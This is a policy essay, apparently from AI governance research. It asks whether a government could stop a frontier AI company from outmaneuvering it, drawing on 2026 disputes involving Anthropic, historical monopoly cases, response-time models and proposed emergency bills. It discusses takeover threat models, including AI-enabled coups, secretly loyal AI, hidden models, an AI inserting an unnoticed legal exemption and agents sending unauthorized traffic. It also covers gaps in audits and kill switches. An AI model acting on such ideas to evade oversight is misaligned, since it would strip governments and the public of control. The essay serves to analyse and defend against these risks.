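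It is hard to tell from one case whether OpenAI agreed out of fear or because it thought the request was sensible. The evidence that it agreed voluntarily would be much stronger if a company had refused, released its model and faced no consequences. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products in an afternoon, and its executives probably took that into account.

A company can avoid both unofficial licensing and the June 2 order by keeping its best model to itself.

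Officials could also use an unpublished process to help a company they like. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives early access to the president's party but not to its opponents, or delays one developer's model while approving a competitor's. If the favored developer were already ahead, this would make premise 3 more likely by weakening rivals the government might later need. The think tank wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule him.

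### How little an obedient company can test

These episodes are good evidence that a government can stop an ordinary company from selling a product. Anthropic shut off its best models the day it received a letter with a doubtful legal basis. It fought the supply-chain designation only in court and in public, and it offered to help its biggest critic replace it. The government did not have to freeze the company's bank accounts or locate its data center in Indiana.

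Because Anthropic obeyed, the government never learned how well those other measures would work. The company had good reasons to comply, since it wanted government customers, needed its cloud providers and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Leaders who expected their AI to make these concerns unimportant within months might have ignored the letter, or pretended to follow it while moving copies of the model elsewhere.

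Anthropic also wasn't trying to hide its actions. It openly refused the Pentagon's term, which was defiance rather than outmaneuvering, and it told officials about Mythos before the public launch. The episodes therefore show little about premise 4, except that in June the government's concern about a widely available model began with a report from another company.

Anthropic also lacked the superhuman strategist that premise 2 requires. Early that year, METR had found that strategic judgment was one of the weak points of the companies' internal models. Anthropic made some ordinary human mistakes. On February 27, the day of the break with the Pentagon, Amodei reportedly sent employees a memo that dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying. The memo leaked within days, and the government later cited it in court. A much better adviser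 would presumably have talked him out of sending it.

Such an adviser might have avoided the dispute. A company that secretly wanted power over the military would have had little reason to argue about two clauses it could not enforce. It could have accepted "all lawful uses", praised the secretary and let its software spread through the Pentagon. That company would have looked like the safer supplier under the approach Hegseth took in February.

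## How earlier governments dealt with dominant firms

Earlier companies, including one with an army, fought their governments much harder than Anthropic did in 2026, but almost all eventually had to give something up. The fastest government acted within a day, while the slowest took 85 years to gain full control.

### American antitrust cases

By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined roughly 90% of American oil, partly because railroads secretly charged it less than its rivals. Ohio won a court order against the company in 1892, but the same men kept running the business together. In 1899 they moved it into a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more permissive. The federal government sued in November 1906, soon after the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of the company turned much of the public against it. The Supreme Court ordered a break-up four and a half years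 later, in May 1911.

Standard Oil's shareholders received stock in more than thirty successor companies, and the prices rose so much that Rockefeller was richer after the break-up than before it. Before the break-up, competitors using new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had already cut the company's share of refining to about two thirds.

AT&T, which ran nearly all of the American telephone system, bargained with Washington for most of a century. In 1913, facing an antitrust challenge, it agreed to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines. The government left the rest of AT&T's business alone. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. But Western Electric also worked on missiles for the army, and in 1953 the defense secretary wrote to the Justice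 Department, urging it not to separate the companies. A House subcommittee later reported that AT&T had supplied a draft of the letter. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of other businesses, such as computing.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, after would-be competitors complained that the company was shutting them out. In 1981 another defense secretary asked the department to drop the case because the military relied on AT&T's network. This time the department's antitrust chief refused. AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later. It kept long distance, Western Electric and its research laboratories, and the settlement lifted the ban on computing. The government had broken up a company with a million employees, but it took nine years from the filing of this suit and 35 from the filing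 of the previous one.

Microsoft supplied the operating system for more than 90% of personal computers when the Justice Department sued it in May 1998, accusing it of using Windows to crush the browser company Netscape. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in June 2000 but suspended the order during the appeal. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but overturned the break-up order. The Bush administration settled in November 2001, leaving Microsoft intact but requiring it to share technical information and stop punishing computer makers that favored its rivals. The settlement came too late for Netscape, which had agreed to sell itself to America Online a month into the trial.

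Google has avoided a break-up twice. In one case, the Justice Department sued over its search engine in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, which it protected by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) reports that Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In September 2025, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its data with rivals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

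The government's case over Google's advertising technology began in January 2023 and ended in much the same way in September 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome "substantial relief" because Google must now connect its tools to competitors' tools. Vaheesan's employer had supported the government in court, and his opinion of the result is clear from his title. Investors also seem to have found the search remedies mild. Alphabet's share price rose 45% over the following year, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), although enthusiasm for its AI probably explains much of that.

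Neither case is over. In July 2026 the government asked an appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides wanted a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three recent attempts by federal agencies to break up large technology companies, all of which failed.

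Two of the judge's reasons for not separating Chrome from Google would also help a frontier company. Google owed much of its position to lawful conduct, such as having the best search engine, and a separation would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". A company that got far ahead by automating its research might not have broken any antitrust law either. In the advertising case, government lawyers warned that Google could keep manipulating its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. That would be a much bigger worry with an AI that was better than any official at finding loopholes.

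The length of these cases would help the company even more. The shortest one that has ended, the Microsoft case, lasted three and a half years, fourteen times as long as a three-month lead.

### Yukos and Ant Group

Russia took the most valuable part of Yukos in about seventeen months. In 2002 Yukos was the country's largest oil company and one of the ten most valuable in the world, according to IISD's *Yukos v. Russia*. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was funding parties that opposed the Kremlin. Yukos lobbyists had also blocked a tax increase on natural resources and protected loopholes for offshore tax havens in 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Government Will Not Take Over Economy, Putin Says*. The authorities arrested Khodorkovsky's associate Platon Lebedev on July 2, 2003, and Khodorkovsky himself on October 25 (Volkov 2012). Two days later, President Putin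 publicly refused to bargain.

Tax officials then billed Yukos for billions of dollars, and in December 2004 the state auctioned its main production company to pay the bill. Yukos filed for bankruptcy in Houston a few days before the auction, and a Texas judge barred Russia's state gas company from bidding. An unknown firm bid unopposed instead and paid about half of what two banks had estimated the production company was worth, according to the law firm website International Arbitration. The state oil company Rosneft bought the unknown firm soon afterwards. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and ceased to exist in November 2007.

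Yukos's former shareholders eventually won in court. In 2014 an international tribunal found that Russian judges had "bent to the will of Russian executive authorities" and awarded the shareholders $50 billion, after deducting a quarter because they had abused the tax rules. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, by which time interest had raised the debt to more than $65 billion. But OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) lists only two tangible successes in collecting it, the sale of some trademarks for €1.6 million and the seizure of a plot of land in London.

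China moved even faster against Ant Group, whose payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users. Ant also arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people, mostly with banks' money, so they bore most of the risk. In November 2020 it was about to raise over $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale ever. On October 24 its founder, Jack Ma, said in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange halted the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

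Restructuring Ant took much longer. In April 2021 regulators ordered it to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and that July regulators fined Ant about $985 million and said that most of its problems were resolved. The company then offered to buy back shares at a valuation of around $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. The state changed who controlled Alipay, an indispensable service, while keeping it running throughout. Ant's case shows that officials don't always have to choose between tolerating such a company and shutting it down.

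### The East India Company

The English East India Company was the only one of these firms with enough soldiers to fight a government. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. It defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighboring provinces, where perhaps 20 million people lived. By 1803 its army had around 200,000 men. Dozens of members of Parliament owned its stock or had made money in its service.

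In the 1690s the East India Company's governor spent tens of thousands of pounds on bribes to protect its monopoly, and Parliament imprisoned him in the Tower of London for refusing to account for the money. In 1698 Parliament chartered a rival company for investors who would lend the government £2 million. The old Company bought a large stake in the rival, competed fiercely with it in Asia and merged with it in 1709, which restored the monopoly.

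The East India Company's position weakened in 1772, when it ran out of money. It had raised its dividend to 12.5%, a famine had killed millions of people in Bengal, and a banking crisis in London had cut off its credit. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which capped dividends, made the directors show ministers their letters from India, and put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of Bengal. As part of the same rescue, the Tea Act let the Company sell tea cheaply in America, and colonists threw a shipment into Boston harbor in December 1773.

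The new arrangements in Bengal worked badly. A majority of the council opposed the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and could outvote him. In 1780 Hastings wounded one of its members in a duel. Ministers in London could now read the letters from India, but each took around six months to arrive.

In 1783 the government of Charles James Fox and Lord North introduced a bill to give control of the East India Company to commissioners named by Parliament. The House of Commons passed it by about two to one. The Company campaigned against the bill and won the support of King George III, who let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed his ministers.

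The next prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, negotiated with the directors before writing his own bill, and the Company's supporters helped him win the election of 1784. His Act, passed that August, created a Board of Control of up to six privy counsellors. They could change the Company's orders on government, war and revenue, but the directors kept the trade and most of the power to appoint staff. The Company had helped bring down one government and then agreed terms with its successor, but this was politics rather than outmaneuvering because it all happened in public.

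The Company's men in India came closer to outmaneuvering Parliament. Pitt's Act declared that conquest in India was against the wishes of the nation. Yet Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, fought the kingdom of Mysore and the Marathas and took large territories from both. London could not stop a war in time when a letter and its answer took a year. By the time Wellesley left, the directors and many ministers were against him, but Britain kept most of the land. He could present London with finished conquests because information traveled slowly, as in premises 4 and 5. But the directors had also objected to the cost of the wars, so Wellesley was defying his employers as well as Parliament.

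Parliament took back the East India Company's privileges in stages, mostly when its charter came up for renewal every twenty years. The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, the rest of its trade in 1833 and the right to choose civil servants in 1853. In 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled. After British troops helped defeat the rebels, the government decided to rule India itself.

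The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior employee of the East India Company, drafted a petition in its defense, pointing out that ministers had supervised the government of India since 1784 and shared the responsibility for its failures. It was a good argument, but the Government of India Act still became law on August 2, 1858, and the Crown took over from the Company on November 1. The shareholders did well even then. Under an agreement made in 1833, Indian taxpayers paid them 10.5% a year until 1874, when the government redeemed their stock at twice its face value.

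The East India Company lasted so long partly because governments wanted its money and few ministers wanted to run India. It also had votes in Parliament and knew far more about India than any official in London. It lost to the government because it depended on Britain for nearly everything else, including a new charter every twenty years, loans in bad years and the Royal Navy in wartime. Its directors and shareholders were close to Parliament, and its army was months away by sea, too far to protect them.

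The Company also could not count on its army. Its British officers would probably have refused to fight their own country, and many of its Indian soldiers turned against it in 1857. AI soldiers with the singular loyalty that Forethought describes would not have held the directors back in this way.

### How the cases compare

The times in the table run from the government's first formal step in the decisive confrontation. For the East India Company, they run from the Regulating Act.

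| Firm | Source of power | Trigger | Instrument | Time to outcome | What the firm or its owners kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | About 90% of oil refining at its peak | Anger over its methods | Antitrust suit | 4.5 years | Stock in every successor company |
| AT&T | Nearly all telephone service | Complaints from competitors | Antitrust suit, then settlement | 7 years to settle, 9 to break up | Long distance, manufacturing and research |
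| Microsoft | Over 90% of PC operating systems | Its treatment of Netscape | Antitrust suit, then settlement | 3.5 years | The whole company |
| Google | Search and advertising technology | Payments to be the default; tying its ad tools together | Two antitrust suits | Almost 5 years and 3 years 8 months; appeals continue | The whole company so far |
| Yukos | Russia's largest oil company | Its chief executive's politics | Arrests, tax bills, forced auction | 17 months to lose its main unit, over 4 years to disappear | An award its owners can barely collect |
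| Ant Group | About a billion users | Risky lending and Ma's speech | Halted share sale, then new supervision | 1 day to halt the sale, 2 years 8 months to restructure | Its business, at about a quarter of the expected value |
| East India Company | An army, taxes and members of Parliament | Near-bankruptcy, later a rebellion | Acts of Parliament | 85 years | Guaranteed dividends until 1874 |

How quickly a government acted depended mostly on how far the law bound the officials who gave the orders. American antitrust lawyers had to prove their case to a judge and then defend it on appeal. Russian officials could rely on their judges, and Chinese regulators did not need a judge at all. Speed also depended on the type of action, even in the United States. Truman seized the steel mills in an evening, and the American orders against Anthropic in 2026 took effect within hours. The antitrust cases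 are therefore weak evidence of what Washington could do in an emergency, but better evidence of how long a company could carry on if officials treated its conduct as an ordinary legal matter.

The East India Company is an exception to this pattern. Parliament could have abolished the Company in any session, and no court could have overruled it. The obstacle was political, because too many people in power profited from the Company or had more urgent problems.

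Russia and China acted quickly, but this harmed their own economies. Russia still owes the Yukos shareholders $65 billion, and it showed other investors how little its courts would protect them. The Chinese campaign that began with Ant spread to other technology companies, whose combined market value fell by more than $1 trillion. Both governments could also use the same methods against a company that had merely annoyed them. The slower American cases hurt investors less, but the ruling came too late to help Netscape, which had already been sold.

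Firms did best when they made a deal before a crisis weakened them. AT&T's concessions of 1913 were small, and it kept most of the telephone system for another seventy years. The East India Company governed in India for 74 years after its bargain with Pitt. By contrast, Putin refused to bargain once Khodorkovsky was in jail. Ma reportedly offered the state any part of Ant it needed, but only on the day before the sale was halted. Microsoft was an exception. It got good terms after losing at trial, with help from an appeals court and a new administration. On this evidence, a frontier company that wanted to keep its freedom would do well to offer to accept modest government supervision early, while officials still considered that a good deal.

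### What the famous cases leave out

Historians remember crackdowns, so a list of famous cases makes governments look stronger than they are. Suppose forty firms tried to gain an advantage that their governments would have wanted to prevent. Thirty gained it quietly and kept it, while ten ended up in open conflict with their governments, and eight of those lost. Someone who studied only the open conflicts would conclude that governments win 80% of the time, when they actually beat only eight of the forty firms, or 20%.

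Nobody knows how often dominant firms have quietly outmaneuvered their governments. AT&T's role in writing the defense secretary's letter is known only because a congressional subcommittee investigated the 1956 settlement. Without that inquiry, the letter would look like independent advice from one department to another. However, many dominant companies had little trouble with their governments simply because officials understood what the companies were doing and did not mind.

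Companies won some less famous confrontations. In 1910 the American banana importer Samuel Zemurray stood to lose his tax exemptions in Honduras under a loan plan backed by the US State Department. Officials in Washington warned him not to interfere, and federal agents watched his associates in New Orleans. He financed an invasion by a former Honduran president anyway. The loan plan collapsed, the former president returned to power, and Zemurray got his concessions. The US government had known roughly what he was planning, but it acted too slowly to prevent it and then accepted the result. But Honduras was a small country far from Washington, and Zemurray was not challenging the government's authority at home.

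The larger problem with the comparison is that none of these firms could out-think the state. They had more money than the officials who opposed them, and AT&T's engineers understood the telephone network better than anyone in Washington did, but both sides drew their lawyers and strategists from the same pool of people. The cases therefore test whether wealth, public dependence or even an army can protect a company from its government, and usually these only gained the company time or better terms. They do not test premise 2, and the closest any of them comes is Mill's petition, which came after the rebellion, when ministers had already decided to take over. A company with better strategic advice would have acted years earlier, when Parliament was still satisfied with the arrangement.

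## Whether a government would use its power in time

Parliament could have taken over the East India Company long before 1858, but for most of that time it had little desire to. A government facing a frontier company might also wait too long. People who expect the company to win mostly discuss its AI, while those who expect the government to win mostly discuss chokepoints. Both groups tend to overlook the time between the first sign of a threat and when a government order takes effect.

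### The stages of a response

A government can stop a company only if its response time is shorter than the company's escape time. Response time is how long the government takes to notice that something is happening, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act. Escape time is how long the company needs to become hard to stop. Both start with the company's first move, whether or not any official knows about it.

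A government can take longer to decide to use a power than to use it. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018. In early December, an analysis by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft in a day, but it let them fly while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, more than three months after its analysis and after China and the European Union had already acted.

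A government can also lose time working out what an incident means. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from the company's agents in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Officials would have started with much less information and access than those engineers, who could examine the company's systems.

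Officials can save time by overlapping the stages, for instance by drafting an order while investigators are still working. But a company with very good AI could slow the government's response and speed up its own escape at the same time, so a small advantage in skill might matter more than it seems.

### Three cases with assumed numbers

All the numbers in this table are assumed and are in days. In each case, the company needs 240 days to become hard to stop. The court dispute is based on the earlier example of an enforcement action with ordinary lawyers on both sides, with a month added before officials suspect anything.

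| Stage | Visible release | Hidden lead | Court dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 | 180 | 30 |
| Understanding | 7 | 60 | 120 |
| Deciding | 5 | 30 | 180 |
| Acting | 1 | 5 | 60 |
| Total | 14 | 275 | 390 |
| Result | 226 days to spare | 35 days late | 150 days late |

The visible release resembles the events of June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline within hours. But officials had known about Mythos since April. President Trump's order on frontier models came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the letter came ten days after the order. A response in 14 days probably requires officials who already know the subject. Even a 14-day response would be too slow if the company planned to publish a model's weights.

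In the hidden case, officials need six months to find out that the company has a much better model. If research ran ten times as fast as before, the company would make five years of progress at the old rate in that time. Even if Congress had given officials emergency powers that cut the time to decide and act from 35 days to three, the response would take 243 days, three too many. If inspectors instead found the model after 90 days, and deciding and acting still took 35, the response would take 185 days and succeed. Other numbers would give other results, but acting fast helps a government little if it learns of the danger late.

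The court dispute takes too long even though the judge grants an injunction. Officials avoid most of this delay if they can issue an order first and defend it in court afterwards.

The 240 days is the least reliable figure in the table, because no company has ever done this. Officials in a real case wouldn't know how much time they had left, and they might assume they had plenty because that was convenient.

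### Why officials might hesitate

Few officials understand frontier AI well enough to be confident in a decision that could cost billions of dollars. Pistillo and colleagues argue that without a consistent view of automated research, policymakers can neither prepare for the risks nor use proposed measures such as emergency orders and contingency plans. An official may have the power to shut a model down but no good way to tell when to do it.

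Much of the available expertise is inside the company. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's safety certification, and after the first crash it depended on Boeing for the fix. A government that asked a frontier company whether its newest model was dangerous would be in a similar position. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments' own operations also depend on the companies they regulate, as do investment and tax revenue in some cases.

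Rivalry with China gives officials another reason to wait. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei has written that the need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. If the government halted the leading American company for 90 days, a Chinese competitor three months behind could catch up. The company could use this argument against a halt, and it would be just as persuasive whether the company was sincere or had something to hide.

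Different parts of the government may also want different things. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while, according to news reports, the National Security Agency was starting to use the company's best model. Such disagreements slow the government down, but they also make it harder for one official to misuse its power.

Officials could save time by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a halt, as stock exchanges do. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading on American exchanges for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, without anyone having to debate it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite such rules as a template for AI. They want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long others take to check it. Suppose a company builds a new model every six weeks and evaluators need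 ten weeks to examine one. Every 60 weeks, the company would build ten models and the evaluators would examine six, adding four to the backlog. A rule could require the company to pause once the backlog reached a fixed size.

They also argue that nobody should count on a power to stop a system until someone has used or tested that power. Governments could test it with drills in which officials and a company practice a shutdown and time each stage.

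### When the company has an ally in government

A government may also be divided over whether to stop the company, and the company may need only one ally in the right office. The East India Company defeated Fox's bill because the king took its side, and AT&T kept its manufacturing arm in 1956 with help from a defense secretary. An ally can make the deciding stage longer, and the stage may never end if the decision belongs to that ally.

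An ambitious official could gain a lot from such a partnership, because the company could supply better legal and political advice than the official's opponents had. In return, the official could protect the company. Forethought counts heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders agencies to use AI that puts presidential directives first and only minimally checks whether they are legal. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts let the president go ahead. A company that knowingly supplied this AI would help one part of the government outmaneuver the rest.

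The company would be only a supplier as long as the president could still replace it, and would have displaced the government once that was no longer possible. The company and the government might not know which was the case until they disagreed.

The president and the company's chief executive would also have good reasons to distrust each other. Forethought points out that AI could let a new ruler replace even close allies, and the chief executive would be an obvious person to replace. The president could not be sure that the company's AI had no secret loyalty to its maker. This suspicion might stop some partnerships from forming. Rival companies would also have a reason to expose a partnership, since it would probably shut them out.

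Faster responses do not help if the officials in charge want the company to succeed. Only people outside the partnership, such as judges, members of Congress or officials in other departments, could then stop the company, and they would need to know what was happening and have the authority to intervene.

### Which premise each remedy would weaken

Several proposals would make the company's plan harder to carry out. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their AI to obey the law instead of the company. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties, shared access to the best models, and several suppliers for critical systems. Two 2026 bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Kill Switch Act*, would create emergency powers.

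| Remedy | Premise it weakens | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of internal models | 3 | A model the company hides |
| AI that obeys the law | 5 | Plans that break no law |
| Audits for secret loyalties | 5 | Loyalties that the auditors' weaker AI cannot find |
| Shared access | 3 and 4 | A model the company hides |
| Several suppliers | 5 | A leader far ahead of the other suppliers |
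| FRONTIER Act auditors | 4 | Political uses of AI |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | 5 | Political uses of AI, and hidden models |
| Kill Switch Act shutdown orders | 5 | AI that does what the company intends |

None of these remedies does much about premises 1 and 2. Shared limits on AI development, such as those OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, could address both, but only if every leading company followed them.

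The sale rule would have to set a deadline for selling a model after a company starts using it internally. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos in February 2026. If the company had been required to sell it to anyone immediately, criminals could have bought a tool for finding flaws in every major operating system before software makers had repaired them. A company might also technically comply but charge a price nobody could pay. Cotra decided against trying to keep several companies at the same level, partly because a closer race leaves less time for safety work. But the sale rule might make the race closer anyway, because rivals could buy the leader's model and train their own on its answers.

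Forethought's version avoids some of this because companies would share their best capabilities with several independent groups, which could include government agencies and outside evaluators, instead of the whole public. It would protect officials less if the company chose groups that were unlikely to object.

An AI that obeyed the law would refuse to hack the army's drones or help executives defy a court order. It would also refuse an illegal order from a president, so this is one of the few remedies that would work against an alliance between the company and the president. But it could still help with most lobbying. In the earlier invented case of the four-hundred-page bill, the company's AI wrote an exemption that nobody else noticed, and it may have broken no law. It is also unclear what such an AI should do when the president and a court disagree about what the law requires.

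Cotra adds that companies would need internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training the AI to do something else. Forethought's more detailed proposal would have auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it, and would require the company's security to withstand its own senior executives. Forethought wants these safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, while auditors still have a reasonable chance of understanding what they examine.

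Forethought proposes that armies buy from several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The second measure would restrain generals and presidents too.

### What the two bills would do

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary could issue a provisional order after preliminarily judging that the danger was imminent, and could do so without warning the company if there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. It would normally also cover later models that the company trained largely on the restricted model or its answers.

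The provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the company waited until day 10, the deadline, to ask for a hearing, and the secretary took the full 30 days to rule, five days would remain to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. Breaking an order could bring fines of $10 million a day and, for people who did so willfully, up to ten years in prison, which executives would probably fear more than the fines.

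The bill could also shorten the noticing stage. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors who could see unredacted records at any time. Auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These audits would address the hidden lead in the table much better than emergency orders alone.

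However, the auditors' reports and the emergency orders would both depend on a narrow definition of catastrophic risk, nearly the same as the one in California's SB 53. The definition would not cover a company that used its model to slip an exemption into a law. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it might not cover a company working for a president.

The bill would give the decision to the commerce secretary alone. It would also make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A secretary who sided with the company could therefore keep the whole executive branch from acting on those grounds, at least until the president appointed someone else.

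The Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. No law guarantees this now, according to a supporter quoted in a press release from the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lieu. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as an AI escaping control or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. Officials would then have to verify, for example through an on-site inspection, that the company had obeyed.

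But the bill is mostly about accidents. It covers AI that a company offers to others, and most of the incidents it lists involve AI doing something its developer did not intend. An obedient model that only a few executives used would seem to fall outside it, although the secretary could change some definitions by rule. The fines would also be too small to deter the biggest companies. At the maximum of $20 million a day, 90 days of defiance would cost $1.8 billion, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's market value in early December 2026.

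Neither bill had made much progress by the autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after July 23, when the sponsors introduced the bill and the House sent it to two committees. Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act in the House the same day. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, new rules on containing models. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced an appeal to House leaders on September 16. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

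Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and supporters would have to start again. Even if the FRONTIER Act became law in July 2027, the government would not have to finish the rules for licensing auditors until about the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The government could issue emergency orders without waiting for those rules, so it might have the power to act before it had auditors who could tell it when to act.

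### How officials could misuse these powers

The most serious objection to the emergency bills is that a government could use powers meant for stopping dangerous companies to punish a company that criticizes the president. The events of 2026 make this objection hard to dismiss. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although an appeals court disagreed in the case under the other law. An official could also use an emergency order to help a favored company by stopping its closest rival. If research were running ten times as fast as before, a 45-day halt would deprive the rival of as much progress as research used to make in 15 months.

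Supporters of emergency powers can point to court review, but the FRONTIER Act would delay most of it until an order was final. A federal court in Washington could then set aside the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and it would have to set a schedule within ten days of the company's suit. While an order was provisional, courts could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company that complained of retaliation would probably have to wait, and if the secretary let the order lapse after 45 days, the company might never get a ruling.

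The boycott of Anthropic and the export controls each lasted less than those 45 days. The hearing would offer limited protection, because the secretary or someone the secretary chose would conduct it.

Congress would get a copy of each order within three days, and the Center for American Progress suggests that it should perhaps also be able to override restrictions on AI models. An override would be difficult because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive action by its own vote. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and they could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Congress would have a stronger check if orders expired unless it voted to extend them, but under the FRONTIER Act the secretary can renew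 a final order without asking Congress.

More checks can also help the company. If three officials must sign an order, an official who wants to abuse the power has to persuade two others, but the company can block the order by winning over any one of the three. One way to ease this conflict is to let any of several officials halt a model for a few days, but require a judge's approval for a longer halt. Since the order would stay in force while the judge considered it, the government would lose little time. A false alarm could still harm the company by halting its model for a few days, but that is much shorter than 45 days.

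Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that no one person can remove government oversight or technically enforced limits, and that leaders might not attempt a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. It also thinks that powerful people should support these limits because they cannot be sure who will hold power later. American politicians had particular reason to agree in late 2026, when Republicans held the White House, Democrats were about to take over the House, and neither party knew who would control the emergency powers after the next presidential election.
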